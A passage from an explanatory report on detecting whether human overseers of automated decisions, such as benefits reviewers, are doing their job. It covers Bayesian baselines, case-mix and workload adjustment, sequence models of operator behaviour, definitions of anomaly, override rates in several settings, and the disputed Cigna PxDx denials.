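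One remedy is to combine her figures with what the office knows about the team. In Bayesian statistics, a prior describes which rates are plausible for a person before anyone looks at her own record. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves for proportions between 0 and 100%. A Beta(4, 96) prior has a mean of 4% and implies that about 95% of reviewers have long-run rates between 1.1% and 8.6%. It carries the same weight as 100 earlier decisions, of which the reviewer overrode four. The office adds her actual decisions to these imaginary ones:

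estimated override rate = (4 + overrides) / (100 + decisions)

| Record | Observed rate | Estimated rate | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 overrides in 50 decisions | 0% | 4/150 = 2.7% | 0.7% to 5.8% |
| 0 overrides in 1,000 decisions | 0% | 4/1,100 = 0.4% | 0.1% to 0.8% |

After 50 decisions, the team's 4% is well within her plausible range, so the office has little reason to think she differs from her colleagues. After 1,000 decisions, about a week's work, her own record outweighs the prior, and 4% is far outside that range. The method also lowers high observed rates toward the team's rate. For example, five overrides in 50 decisions are an observed rate of 10%, but the estimate is 6%.

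The result depends on the weight of the prior. A Beta(40, 960) prior also has a mean of 4%, but it counts as much as 1,000 earlier decisions, so the estimate after 1,000 decisions without an override would still be 2%. The office should set the weight by how much its reviewers differ from one another over long periods. If they differ widely, the prior should be weak, because using a strong prior means assuming that everyone is close to the team average, which hides the unusual reviewer the monitor is meant to find.

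### Allowing for the mix of cases

More data does not correct an unfair comparison. Suppose a reviewer overrides the system in 20 of 1,000 decisions, while her team's average is 4%. At the team's rate, she would be expected to make 40 overrides, with a standard deviation of 6.2 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96). Her count is 3.2 standard deviations below that, which would rarely happen by chance if the team's rate were a fair baseline for her.

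But her cases may have been easier. Suppose that reviewers generally override 1% of decisions on simple claims and 13% of decisions on complex ones. A quarter of the team's claims are complex, which produces the 4% average. Only 100 of her 1,000 claims were complex, because the office had assigned her mostly to renewals. The fair comparison is what her colleagues would have done with her cases:

| | Cases | Chance of override | Expected overrides |
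|---|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Complex claims | 100 | 13% | 13 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 22 |

Her 20 overrides are now only two fewer than expected. The standard deviation of the expected count is 4.5, so her total is about 0.4 standard deviations below expected, a difference small enough to need no explanation.

The same calculation works when every case has its own probability. The office fits a statistical model, such as a logistic regression, to many reviewers' past decisions and uses it to predict the chance, p, that a typical reviewer would override each case. The expected number of overrides is the sum of p over all the cases, and its variance is the sum of p × (1 − p). The standard score is the actual count minus the expected count, divided by the square root of the variance.

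The model can use facts that were fixed before the reviewer opened the case, such as the type of claim, the sum involved and the machine's stated confidence. It should not use her reading time or the number of documents she opened. Cases that people read quickly have fewer overrides, so a model that includes reading time would predict few overrides for a reviewer who skims, and her low count would then look normal. If reviewers can choose their own cases, the case mix also depends partly on their choices, and a reviewer who avoids complex claims will look normal after the adjustment for case mix.

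The model also predicts what colleagues would have done, even if that would have been a mistake, so the only careful reviewer in a careless team will still look unusual. Finally, the calculation assumes that careful reviewers differ only by chance. Some are stricter than others, so the true spread is wider than the formula gives, and large scores are somewhat less unusual than they appear.

### Allowing for workload

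Normal performance also depends on an overseer's workload. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, measured this with a simulated radar screen. Participants clicked on moving objects to see details such as speed, altitude and origin, then followed a decision tree to label each one hostile or non-hostile. Even someone who follows the tree without error labels 87% of hostile objects correctly (the true-positive rate) and wrongly labels 4.6% of non-hostile objects as hostile (the false-positive rate).

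Each participant completed 24 two-minute rounds, each with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects to label. In earlier trials, labelling one object took 9 to 15 seconds, so even at the fastest of those speeds a person could not label 15 objects in a round. If a round ended with objects unlabelled, the system randomly labelled each one "hostile" or "non-hostile", with roughly equal probability.

A simple model came within ten percentage points of the measured rates. It assumes that a person needs 12 seconds per object and follows the tree for the first ten objects, while the system guesses the rest. With 12 objects, the model gives a true-positive rate of 81% and a false-positive rate of 12%. With 15 objects, the rates are 75% and 20%. These changes are smaller than the model's error of up to ten points, so the model is a better guide to their direction than to their size.

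In this model, people judge the objects they reach as well as they did under lighter workloads. Results get worse only because people never reach some objects and the researchers chose to have the system guess those. The experiment is therefore evidence that the combined results depend on workload, but not that people under pressure make worse judgements. It may also understate the effect of workload, because the researchers discarded data from the ten participants, out of 28, who completed less than 55% of their tasks. A second group, with 14 valid participants, had similar rates, which suggests that a baseline from one group can apply to comparable people. But that group rarely had more than nine objects in a round, so the comparison did not cover the heavier workloads.

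For the benefits office, the effect on the records depends on what happens to cases the reviewer doesn't have time to read. Suppose her daily load rises from 200 to 300 cases, and she still reads 200 properly but approves the other 100 unread. Of the day's 12 wrong decisions, she sees eight and catches six, so her hit rate falls from 75% to 50%. She still makes ten overrides, so her override rate falls from 5% to 3.3%. Random labels raised the false-positive rate in the radar experiment, but approval by default lowers it in the office, because the reviewer cannot needlessly override a case she doesn't read.

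The office can add the day's workload to the model that predicts overrides, or compare busy days only with other busy days. The reviewer's 3.3% override rate would then look normal for a 300-case day, which is fair to her. But the adjustment also hides the fact that six wrong decisions now get through each day instead of two, so the office still needs to monitor workload separately.

### The order and timing of actions

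Counts and averages lose the order of events. A reviewer who opens a medical certificate before approving the claim produces the same daily totals as one who opens it afterwards. Sequence models keep the order, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built several in 2010 and 2011 for people who supervise unmanned vehicles.

*Predictive models of human supervisory control behavioral patterns using hidden semi-Markov models* (Boussemart and Cummings, 2011) used the records of 49 people who each spent ten minutes on a simulator. Each person supervised a mixed team of high-altitude aircraft, lower-flying aircraft and underwater vehicles that searched for targets. Software assigned each vehicle its next target, sometimes poorly, and the operator could correct the assignment. Operators also steered vehicles around threats and searched camera images for particular objects.

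The simulator logged every click. The researchers translated the clicks into events that combine a vehicle type with an action, such as "change the destination of an underwater vehicle". They fitted a hidden semi-Markov model (HSMM), which assumes that the operator is always in one of a few states that the log does not show directly. They selected a version with five states: planning for each of the three vehicle types, and camera searches with each of the two types that do them.

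| Part of the model | What it describes | Example for the lower-flying aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | What the operator is busy with | Planning a route |
| Transition | The chance that one state follows another | After a camera search, planning comes next with probability 0.79 |
| State duration | How long the operator stays in a state | A camera search takes 28.5 seconds on average, and planning about 8 |
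| Observed action | The chance of each logged event within a state | During planning, 41% of events are changes of destination and 30% are selections on the map |

In the fitted model, a camera search follows planning with probability 0.72 for the lower-flying aircraft and 0.33 for the underwater vehicles. This difference makes practical sense because underwater vehicles are slower, so the operator has time to do something else before one arrives.

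In a plain hidden Markov model, the operator has the same chance of leaving a state at every step, so the shortest stay is the most probable. This is a poor description of a camera search, which usually takes nearly half a minute. The HSMM adds a distribution of durations for each state, which means more numbers to estimate. The researchers worked in half-second steps and allowed for stays of up to 45 seconds, so a separate probability for every possible duration would take 90 numbers per state, or 450 for five states. Describing each state's durations by a normal curve takes two numbers per state, or ten in all. The normal-curve version did better on a criterion that weighs a model's fit to the data against its number of parameters.

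The model measures how usual a sequence is by multiplying the probabilities along it. Suppose an operator finishes a camera search with a lower-flying aircraft, moves on to planning (0.79) and changes the aircraft's destination (0.41). The probability of these two steps together is about 0.32, which the model multiplies by the probability of the time the operator took. The states are hidden, so the model adds up the probabilities of all the paths through them that could have produced the same clicks. A sequence with a very low total differs from the behaviour the model learned.

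Raw probabilities are awkward for continuous monitoring because each additional event makes the total probability smaller. Boussemart and Cummings scored how well the model predicted the operator's behaviour. Before each event, the model ranks what might come next. The prediction gets full marks if the event was first on the list, a fifth of the marks if it was fifth, and none if it was lower. The timing prediction gets full marks if the actual duration was within one standard deviation of it. The score is an average over the last ten events, on a scale from 50 (no better than chance) to 100 (perfect). A fall in the score means the operator has become less predictable.

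The model scored 78.3 for predicting the next event, 97.3 for timing, and 88.1 when both counted equally. The generous tolerance accounts for much of the timing score, because about two-thirds of values on any normal curve lie within one standard deviation of the mean. With a tolerance of 0.03 standard deviations or less, the timing score dropped to between 55 and 60. A plain hidden Markov model with eight states predicted the next event slightly better, scoring 83.0 against 79.5 for the five-state HSMM in that comparison, so an organisation that does not need timing could use the simpler model.

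A model must predict ordinary behaviour well to detect unusual behaviour, but accurate prediction is not enough to show that it can. The study's participants were trying to earn a high score on the task, and they were not compared with people who neglected it. Boussemart and Cummings warn that a single low score from the model may not indicate a problem, since people are rarely fully predictable. Even a run of low scores shows only that the operator's behaviour differs from the model's predictions. For example, if several systems failed at once, an operator might respond perfectly and still get low scores from the model because its training data contained no such emergency. The researchers leave it to a human supervisor to decide whether the difference is good or bad.

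They also limit the method to work that involves regular use of controls. A nuclear plant operator or self-driving car's safety driver who watches for hours without touching anything gives the model nothing to analyse. The benefits reviewer suits the method much better because she opens, reads, checks and decides 200 times a day. A model could learn how long she usually spends on a document before she approves a claim.

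### Training with and without labels

An organisation can train such a model in two ways. In supervised training, experts first label stretches of the record with the state they believe the operator was in. In unsupervised training, an algorithm starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts them until the model fits the recorded events as well as it can. *Supervised vs Unsupervised Learning for Operator State Modeling in Unmanned Vehicle Settings* (Boussemart, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) compared the two on data from the same simulator, using hidden Markov models without durations.

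For the supervised models, the researchers analysed the task and defined four states: normal navigation, monitoring, camera searches and steering around threats. These labels covered about 80% of the training sequences, and the researchers dropped the events that did not fit. They tried a classic training method, which counts how often each labelled state follows another, and a smoothed one that needed a lot of manual tuning. The unsupervised model fitted the data best. Neither supervised model had a distinct state for the high-altitude aircraft, although operators had to use these aircraft before searching for unknown targets. The unsupervised model included these rarer interactions in a state that also covered camera searches with underwater vehicles.

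The comparison somewhat favours unsupervised training, because the models were scored on how probable they made the recorded events, which is what the unsupervised algorithm maximises. Boussemart and colleagues also concede that better labels might have changed the result. Their main argument is that nobody can produce reliable labels, since an operator who sits still may be solving a problem or thinking about something else.

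The same holds for the benefits reviewer, whose records cannot prove that she was reading attentively. But if many people in an office skim, an unsupervised algorithm may find a common state in which approvals follow each other every few seconds, and the model will then treat that state as part of normal work. Someone still has to examine the states and decide what they represent.

### A display for the supervisor

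A falling prediction score is of little use to a supervisor who can't interpret it. In *The Design of a HSMM-Based Operator State Modeling Display*, Castonia, Boussemart and Cummings (2010) designed a screen for the leader of a team of two to four operators, each of whom controls several unmanned vehicles. They first analysed what information the leader needs, then tested the display in an experiment.

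Supervisors with the display stepped in without good reason less often, whether alerts came one at a time or several at once. They also made more accurate decisions when alerts came one at a time. Castonia's master's thesis, *The design of a HSMM-based operator state monitoring display*, adds that they responded faster to single alerts, but that the display made no difference to accuracy or total response time with simultaneous alerts. The display did not measurably increase supervisors' mental workload, which Castonia assessed by giving them a second task alongside the first.

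The reduction in needless interruptions is encouraging, because a supervisor who keeps disturbing operators who are working properly also does harm. However, accuracy did not improve when alerts were simultaneous, which is a more serious limitation because that is when a supervisor most needs help. Castonia also points out that a team commander cannot be expected to know the probability theory behind the model and may misread its output. Boussemart and Cummings conclude from this line of work that the models are useful for detecting anomalies, but that their complexity may limit their use in real time.

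### What newer sequence models add

More recent work uses neural networks to learn sequences. In *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on employees' computer activity. A hidden Markov model predicts the next state only from the current one, whereas a transformer compares every part of a sequence with every other part. What an employee did months ago can therefore affect what counts as normal for her today.

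The researchers divided each person's record into 501 days with up to nine sessions a day, and described each session by 35 features, most of them counts of particular events. They trained the network to reproduce its own input, using only normal activity. A network trained this way reproduces normal records closely but makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones. The size of this reconstruction error is the anomaly score, and a separate algorithm determines which errors are large enough to flag.

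The gain in detection seems to come mainly from arranging the data as a sequence. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin also tested an autoencoder, an older kind of network that, like the transformer, learns to reproduce its input. When the autoencoder received an ordinary table of features, it did much worse than the transformer, but it did about as well in the combined test once it received the data in sequence. The dataset is synthetic and imitates an invented organisation, and the researchers call for validation on real records.

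The method has other limitations for an office that wants to monitor its reviewers. It follows the order of sessions but only counts the events within each one, so a reviewer who approves claims before opening the documents would look the same as one who reads them first. The MIT models could in principle detect this difference. The method also needs training data free of anomalies. The researchers had such data because their dataset labels the malicious users, but a real office cannot be sure which of its past reviewers were paying attention.

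The transformer is also much harder to interpret. It has about 5.4 million adjustable parameters, while the five-state HSMM consists of a few tables and curves that a person can read. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin applied explanation methods to the algorithms that flag the errors but not to the transformer, and they recommend that future work apply them there too. Until then, a supervisor who asks why a reviewer's week had a high score can learn that the network reproduced that week badly, but not necessarily what the reviewer did differently.

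## What counts as an anomaly

A standard score or a sequence model can show that a reviewer's week was unusual, but not whether the office should be looking for unusual weeks. *Anomaly detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of the methods, describes the task as finding patterns in data "that do not conform to expected behavior". Expected behavior can mean what an office predicts or what it requires. An office predicts that its reviewers will override about 4% of decisions, and it requires them to read the files. A reviewer can override about 4% of decisions without reading the files, or read every file and override far more or far fewer.

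So far, an anomaly has meant a departure from the baseline, a definition that relies on prediction. An office could instead look for activity that breaks a fixed rule, or for activity that fails to do the job.

### Activity that is rare

Clifton (2022), in lecture slides from Purdue University, calls the notion of an outlier highly subjective and dependent on the field. He adds that most definitions involve describing a distribution for normal data and then looking for deviations from it. This approach is useful because nobody has to list the possible kinds of bad oversight in advance. A statistical monitor might detect that a reviewer has suddenly started approving every claim from one town, even if the office never thought to look for that.

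One drawback of a cut-off based on rarity is that it fixes the number of alarms in advance. Suppose the office flags the most unusual 1% of working days. If ten reviewers each work 220 days a year, it will flag 22 of their 2,200 days, whether all the reviewers worked well or none did.

Rarity also does not separate good days from bad. If the reviewer averages ten overrides a day, a day with 19 is as far from her average as a day with one, but she may have reached 19 because she caught a fault that affected a whole batch of claims.

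### Activity that breaks a fixed rule

Carmakers already apply a fixed rule to people's attention. Since 7 July 2026, all new passenger cars and vans in the EU must have a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) set the technical limits. The system measures how long the driver's gaze stays in "Area 3", roughly the part of the cabin more than 30 degrees below eye level, such as the driver's lap. Area 3 normally excludes the windscreen and windows, a 10-degree margin around them, the roof, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side.

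| Speed of the car | Longest gaze into Area 3 before a warning | Distance covered in that time at the lowest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h or more | 6 seconds | 33 metres |
| 50 km/h or more | 3.5 seconds | 49 metres |

The system may take up to 1.5 seconds longer when something about the driver, the car or the surroundings interferes with it.

These limits do not depend on what drivers usually do. A preparatory report for the European Commission cites evidence that the most dangerous distractions appear to be those that take the eyes off the road, such as texting. If every driver in a country texted at the wheel, texting would be normal by a baseline, but the fixed limits would still trigger a warning for each driver. The limits also require no record of a driver's past behaviour. The system has at most a minute of driving to calibrate itself, and the regulation forbids it to identify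 the driver.

However, the rule measures gaze, which is only a substitute for attention. A driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else stays within the limits, although manufacturers may add warnings for that kind of distraction. A driver can also divide a long look into short ones. The system must ignore very brief glances away from Area 3, but each manufacturer sets the cutoff, which must be at least 50 milliseconds. Someone who repeatedly looks at a phone for three seconds and then at the road for one could therefore spend three-quarters of the time looking at the phone without a warning, although a single four-second look at a low screen triggers one even on an empty motorway.

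The benefits office could forbid approvals within 20 seconds of opening a file. This rule would work from a reviewer's first day, be easy to explain, and catch skimming even if everyone in the office did it. But it would also flag a reviewer who reads a group of related claims together and then approves them in quick succession, and it would miss one who opens each file and waits 20 seconds without reading it before approving.

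A rule is also specific to the task it was written for. The EU allows the distraction system to switch itself off when another system is doing all the driving and monitors the driver in its own way. Similarly, an office that moves its reviewers from renewals to disability claims would have to reconsider its 20-second rule.

### Activity that fails to do the job

The office ultimately wants somebody to catch the machine's mistakes, so it could define an anomaly as an oversight failure. This definition has the right target but is the hardest to apply.

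A single missed intervention does not count as an anomaly. A reviewer who catches 75% of the system's wrong decisions, and sees eight of them a day, will catch all eight on only about 10% of days (0.75 to the power of 8). If the office treated every miss as a failure, it would accuse a competent reviewer on about nine days out of ten. To count as an anomaly, a failure has to last for some time, and the decision log does not record such a failure directly.

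The three definitions give different answers even in simple cases:

| Activity | Rare? | Breaks the 20-second rule? | Fails to do the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer reads 30 related claims together, then approves them in two minutes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reviewer has always waited 25 seconds and approved without reading | Not for her | No | Yes |
| Everyone in an office approves unread files after ten seconds | Not for that office | Yes | Yes |
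| A reviewer overrides 25 claims because the machine has a fault | Yes | No | No |

It is safest to use "anomaly" only for the first of these and to treat an anomaly as a reason to look for an oversight failure.

### Single, contextual and collective anomalies

Chandola and colleagues divided anomalies into three types, and this classification has become standard. One type, the point anomaly, is a single record that stands out from all the others, such as a day on which the reviewer overrides 60 decisions instead of the usual ten.

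A contextual anomaly is unusual only because of its circumstances. An approval after 20 seconds may be ordinary for a renewal and very odd for a disputed disability claim. As Clifton notes, this type requires a notion of context, so somebody has to decide which circumstances matter. An office that does not record the type of claim cannot detect the odd approval.

A collective anomaly is a set of records that is unusual as a whole, though each one may be normal. For example, a single approval is normal for a reviewer who usually overrides 4% of decisions, but the chance that she approves all 200 in a day is 0.96 to the power of 200, or about 0.03%. That would happen by luck about once in 3,500 working days. A monitor that examines each decision separately would not detect that a reviewer had stopped reading the cases and was approving them all.

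The records in the set need to be related in some way, and in this example she made them all on the same day. Detecting bribery may require a different relationship. Thirty approvals spread over two months could each look unremarkable until somebody sorts them by bank account and finds that the same account received every payment.

*A Formal Approach to Anomaly Detection* adds a fourth type, the collective contextual anomaly, in which a set of records is unusual only for its context. Suppose reviewers override 1% of simple claims and 13% of complex ones. The probability of 50 approvals in a row is then about 61% if all the claims are simple and about 0.1% if they are all complex. This type probably matters most for monitoring overseers, because each approval made without reading looks ordinary on its own, and the normal length of a run of approvals depends on the kind of case.

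### Why the override rate cannot settle the matter

Many organisations will look first at the override rate, because it is easy to calculate. It depends on three quantities: the machine's error rate (e), the reviewer's hit rate (h) and the share of right decisions that she needlessly overrides (f). Out of all decisions, a share e is wrong, and she overrides a share h of those, which contributes eh. The remaining 1 − e are right, and she overrides a share f of those. Adding the two gives

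override rate = eh + (1 − e)f

Now take two reviewers who work with the same machine, which gets 4% of decisions wrong.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Reviewer A (h = 75%, f = 1%) | Reviewer B (h = 25%, f = 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overridden | 30 | 10 |
| Right decisions overridden | 9.6 | 28.8 |
| Override rate | 3.96% | 3.88% |
| Wrong decisions let through | 10 | 30 |

B lets through three times as many errors as A and undoes three times as many correct decisions, yet their override rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. To detect a difference this small with reasonable confidence (two standard deviations), the office would need about 470,000 decisions from each, or more than nine years' work. Even then, it would know only that A overrides slightly more often, not who is better.

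Even if the office knows the machine's error rate, it has one equation with two unknowns, the reviewer's hit rate, h, and her rate of needless overrides. An override rate of 3.96% is compatible with any hit rate from zero to 99%. The reviewer could be overriding about 4% of the right decisions and none of the wrong ones, or catching nearly every error and never overriding needlessly. To tell which, the office needs to measure h separately, for instance with seeded cases.

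Override rates are most informative when they are far from the machine's error rate. If the machine makes 40 errors in 1,000 decisions and a reviewer overrides only ten decisions, she has missed at least 30 errors. If she overrides 90, at least 50 of the overrides were needless. These limits follow from the counts alone, though the office has to know the machine's error rate, perhaps from an audit of past cases. The limits weaken as the override rate approaches the error rate. When both are 4%, the reviewer could have caught every error or none, so a match between the two rates is not enough to reassure a manager.

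### No override rate is normal everywhere

The same formula explains why override rates from real workplaces vary so much. Poland's job centres, where advisors had little practical freedom to disagree with the profiling algorithm, are at the low end. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, staff interviewed each unemployed person at a computer. The system gave each entry a score from 0 to 8, and an algorithm used the result to assign a profile. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that staff changed fewer than one profile in 100.

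That figure is weak evidence that the staff agreed with the algorithm, because the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the government's decision to scrap the system, cites an official evaluation which found that 44% of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change. These opinions are about the whole system, so they do not show how many individual profiles were wrong.

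The override count may also miss some disagreement. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of the counsellors, describes open-ended questions that could prompt long replies, which the counsellors had to fit into a list of set answers. A counsellor who expected an unhelpful profile could have chosen a different answer during the interview, and the log would have shown no override.

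Doctors often override the warnings that hospital software shows when they order a drug, such as that the patient is allergic to it or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found override rates between 49% and 96%. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatient care*, found that US outpatient doctors overrode 52.6% of about 157,000 warnings they received from 2009 to 2011.

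| Setting | What the rate counts | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres, report of 2015 | Profiles that staff changed | Under 1% |
| Users of the coding agent Claude Code, the figure that Salerno and colleagues cite | Permission requests that users did not approve | 7% |
| US outpatient doctors, 2009–2011 (Nanji and colleagues) | Drug warnings that doctors overrode | 52.6% |
| Earlier studies of drug warnings (van der Sijs and colleagues) | Drug warnings that doctors overrode | 49% to 96% |

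A doctor can override half of her warnings without being careless, because software that warns too readily produces many warnings that she should reject. Nanji and colleagues judged that 53% of doctors' overrides were appropriate, so out of every 100 warnings, the doctors rejected about 28 rightly and 25 wrongly. The study also provides a real counterpart to reviewers A and B, because the doctors overrode two types of warning at almost the same rate with very different results. They overrode 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of kidney warnings, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney overrides.

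The override rate also depends on the denominator. The 157,000 warnings came from about two million drug orders, most of which triggered no warning. The doctors overrode 53% of the warnings, but only about 4% of the software's decisions if each order without a warning counts as a decision that the order is safe. An office that wants to borrow a "normal" rate from elsewhere therefore needs to know how that rate was calculated.

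### When the whole group approves without reading

Comparing people within one workplace avoids this problem, but it can make negligence look normal if most of the group is negligent. Suppose nine of ten reviewers approve everything without reading it, and the tenth overrides 4% of decisions. The group's mean override rate is 0.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. The nine are each 0.3 standard deviations below the mean, which is unremarkable. The tenth is 3 standard deviations above it, the highest possible score in a group of ten.

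Something like this may have happened at Cigna, a US health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna process called PxDx. Software checks whether the test or treatment on a claim matches a diagnosis for which Cigna considers it necessary. If it does not, the claim goes to a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims, who signs the denial. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds for each. One doctor denied 121,000. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time.

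The 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of work at 1.2 seconds each, and 12,000 hours at the benefits reviewer's pace of 2 minutes and 24 seconds. If the figures are right, a doctor who spent five minutes reading a patient's file would have taken 250 times as long as average, so a peer baseline would have flagged that doctor instead of the ones who weren't reading the files. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

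Fixed rules do not always correct such a norm, because management may set them to speed up reviews. A follow-up report, which the US doctors' group PNHP reposted, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 with target times for other kinds of review. The target for a prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides in advance whether to pay for an expensive treatment, was four minutes. One doctor recalled medical directors telling her they could not do a good job in that time.

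Cigna rejects the account of PxDx, calling the original reporting "biased and incomplete" and denying that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a public statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and said that nobody goes without care because of it, since it runs after treatment. Cigna also reports that the process automatically approves and pays 94% of the claims, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all the company's claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document summarising both sides' positions, Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and maintain that the doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a denial.

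Much of this dispute is about what the doctors' job was. Cigna says the coverage policy already contains the medical judgement, and the doctor confirms that the claim falls outside it. The patients suing Cigna argue that the doctor owed each of them an individual judgement. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim would leave no time to read a patient's file. It seems too short even for the check Cigna describes, unless the doctors signed off batches of claims with the same mismatch and consulted the policy once per batch. ProPublica's figures count denials but not how often doctors refused to sign, so they give no override rate.

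Later corrections would not reveal much either. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed against the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. An internal Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx denial. If that was right, 95% of the denials were not reviewed on appeal, and any mistakes among them probably stayed hidden.

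The lawsuit began in California in 2023 and is still open. In March 2025, the judge dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits and removed three of the six plaintiffs, according to Cigna's formal answer (2025). He let claims for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in the members' interests) go forward. *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) links this ruling to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

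Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Both sides had proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs reply by 15 March. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The California case has not reached trial, so the reported review times remain in dispute.

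### A rare act that was right

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre when the satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He later explained to David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The alarm was false, and investigators concluded that the satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

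A baseline of Petrov's earlier shifts would have contained nothing like his decision, so the decision would have been an extreme anomaly, even though making such decisions is an overseer's job. The record of it was also incomplete because he had not filled in his log during the alert, which investigators later questioned him about.

The Petrov example calls for some caution because people remember him for having been right. An officer who dismissed a real attack on the same reasoning would have left the same record until the missiles landed, so Petrov's behaviour alone could not show whether he was right.

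### Difference and meaning

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a general version of this argument in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on computer networks. They asked why few organisations used machine learning to detect unusual network traffic in daily operations, when it had succeeded in areas such as product recommendations. Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding things that do not belong. A detector that has learned only normal activity has to treat everything else as suspect. That would be reasonable in a closed world, where the training data covered every kind of normal activity, but real networks constantly produce new and harmless traffic.

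They also describe a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what its operator needs to know. The detector reports that some traffic differs from past traffic, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. That depends partly on local policy, since one organisation may forbid file-sharing that another allows. For the benefits office, the equivalent gap is between "her approvals were unusually fast this week" and "she has stopped reading".

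Sommer and Paxson advised researchers working on anomaly detection to choose a narrow target, to understand how the activity they want to find would show up in the data, and to examine why a detector works when it does. An office following this advice would look for a specific behaviour rather than for "unusual reviewers" in general. It might flag approvals of claims whose medical certificate nobody opened, except for claims that the reviewer had already studied in a batch. An alarm from such a rule comes with a possible explanation that a supervisor can check.

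Experts can also help by judging the detector's results. *AI²* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016) describes a security system that shows its most unusual findings to human analysts and learns from their verdicts. It detected about three times as many attacks as outlier detection alone, with a fifth as many false alerts. This is good evidence that expert judgement can narrow the gap, but the result may not carry over fully to overseers. A supervisor looking into a reviewer's fast week has less evidence than a security analyst, who can often establish that an attack took place. If she wrongly decides that the reviewer was careless, the system will learn from her mistake.

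Context can also narrow the gap, even for the override rate. Suppose the machine errs on 1% of simple claims and 13% of complex ones, and a quarter of all claims are complex, so the overall error rate is still 4%. Reviewers A and B each keep their hit rate and their rate of needless overrides on both kinds of claim.

| Override rate | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 1.7% | 3.2% |
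| Complex claims | 10.6% | 5.9% |
| All claims | 3.96% | 3.88% |

The totals are as close as before, but the split clearly separates the two reviewers. A overrides six times as often where the machine errs more, and B less than twice as often. The office is using its knowledge of the machine's weak points to see whether each reviewer objects more where errors are more common. This differs from adjusting for case mix, which makes comparisons fair between reviewers with different cases, because A and B have the same mix.

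Splitting the figures by complexity can still mislead. A reviewer who knows that complex claims often go wrong could pick 10.6% of them and 1.7% of the simple ones at random, without opening a file. Her figures would match A's in every row, but she would catch fewer than four of the 40 errors in 1,000 decisions, while A catches 30.

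## When normal behaviour changes over time

A baseline describes how an overseer worked in the past, but few overseers work the same way in their second year as in their first week. Statisticians call this gradual change drift. It can mean that an overseer has stopped doing her job, or that she or the machine has improved.

### Why an overseer's behaviour drifts

A new reviewer in the benefits office soon learns which oddities in a file are harmless, so she makes fewer needless overrides and approves cases faster. Her override rate and approval times would change in much the same way if she had stopped reading the files.

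She may also come to trust the machine more because it has become more accurate. Suppose a new version makes four wrong decisions a day instead of eight, and she responds by reading only 150 of her 200 files. On average she then lets through 1.75 wrong decisions a day, slightly fewer than the two she let through when she read every file. Claimants are no worse off, but if her instructions are to read every file, she is not following them, and the office has to decide whether to change the instructions or her habits.

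Rising workload can push her towards approving cases unread. The office is to blame for that, but still nobody is checking those cases.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequences. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which repeated exposure to security warnings reduced people's attention to them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent, describes approval fatigue, a related effect in which users of AI agents stop paying close attention to what they approve. Zhong and colleagues found that some users turn on automatic approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session.

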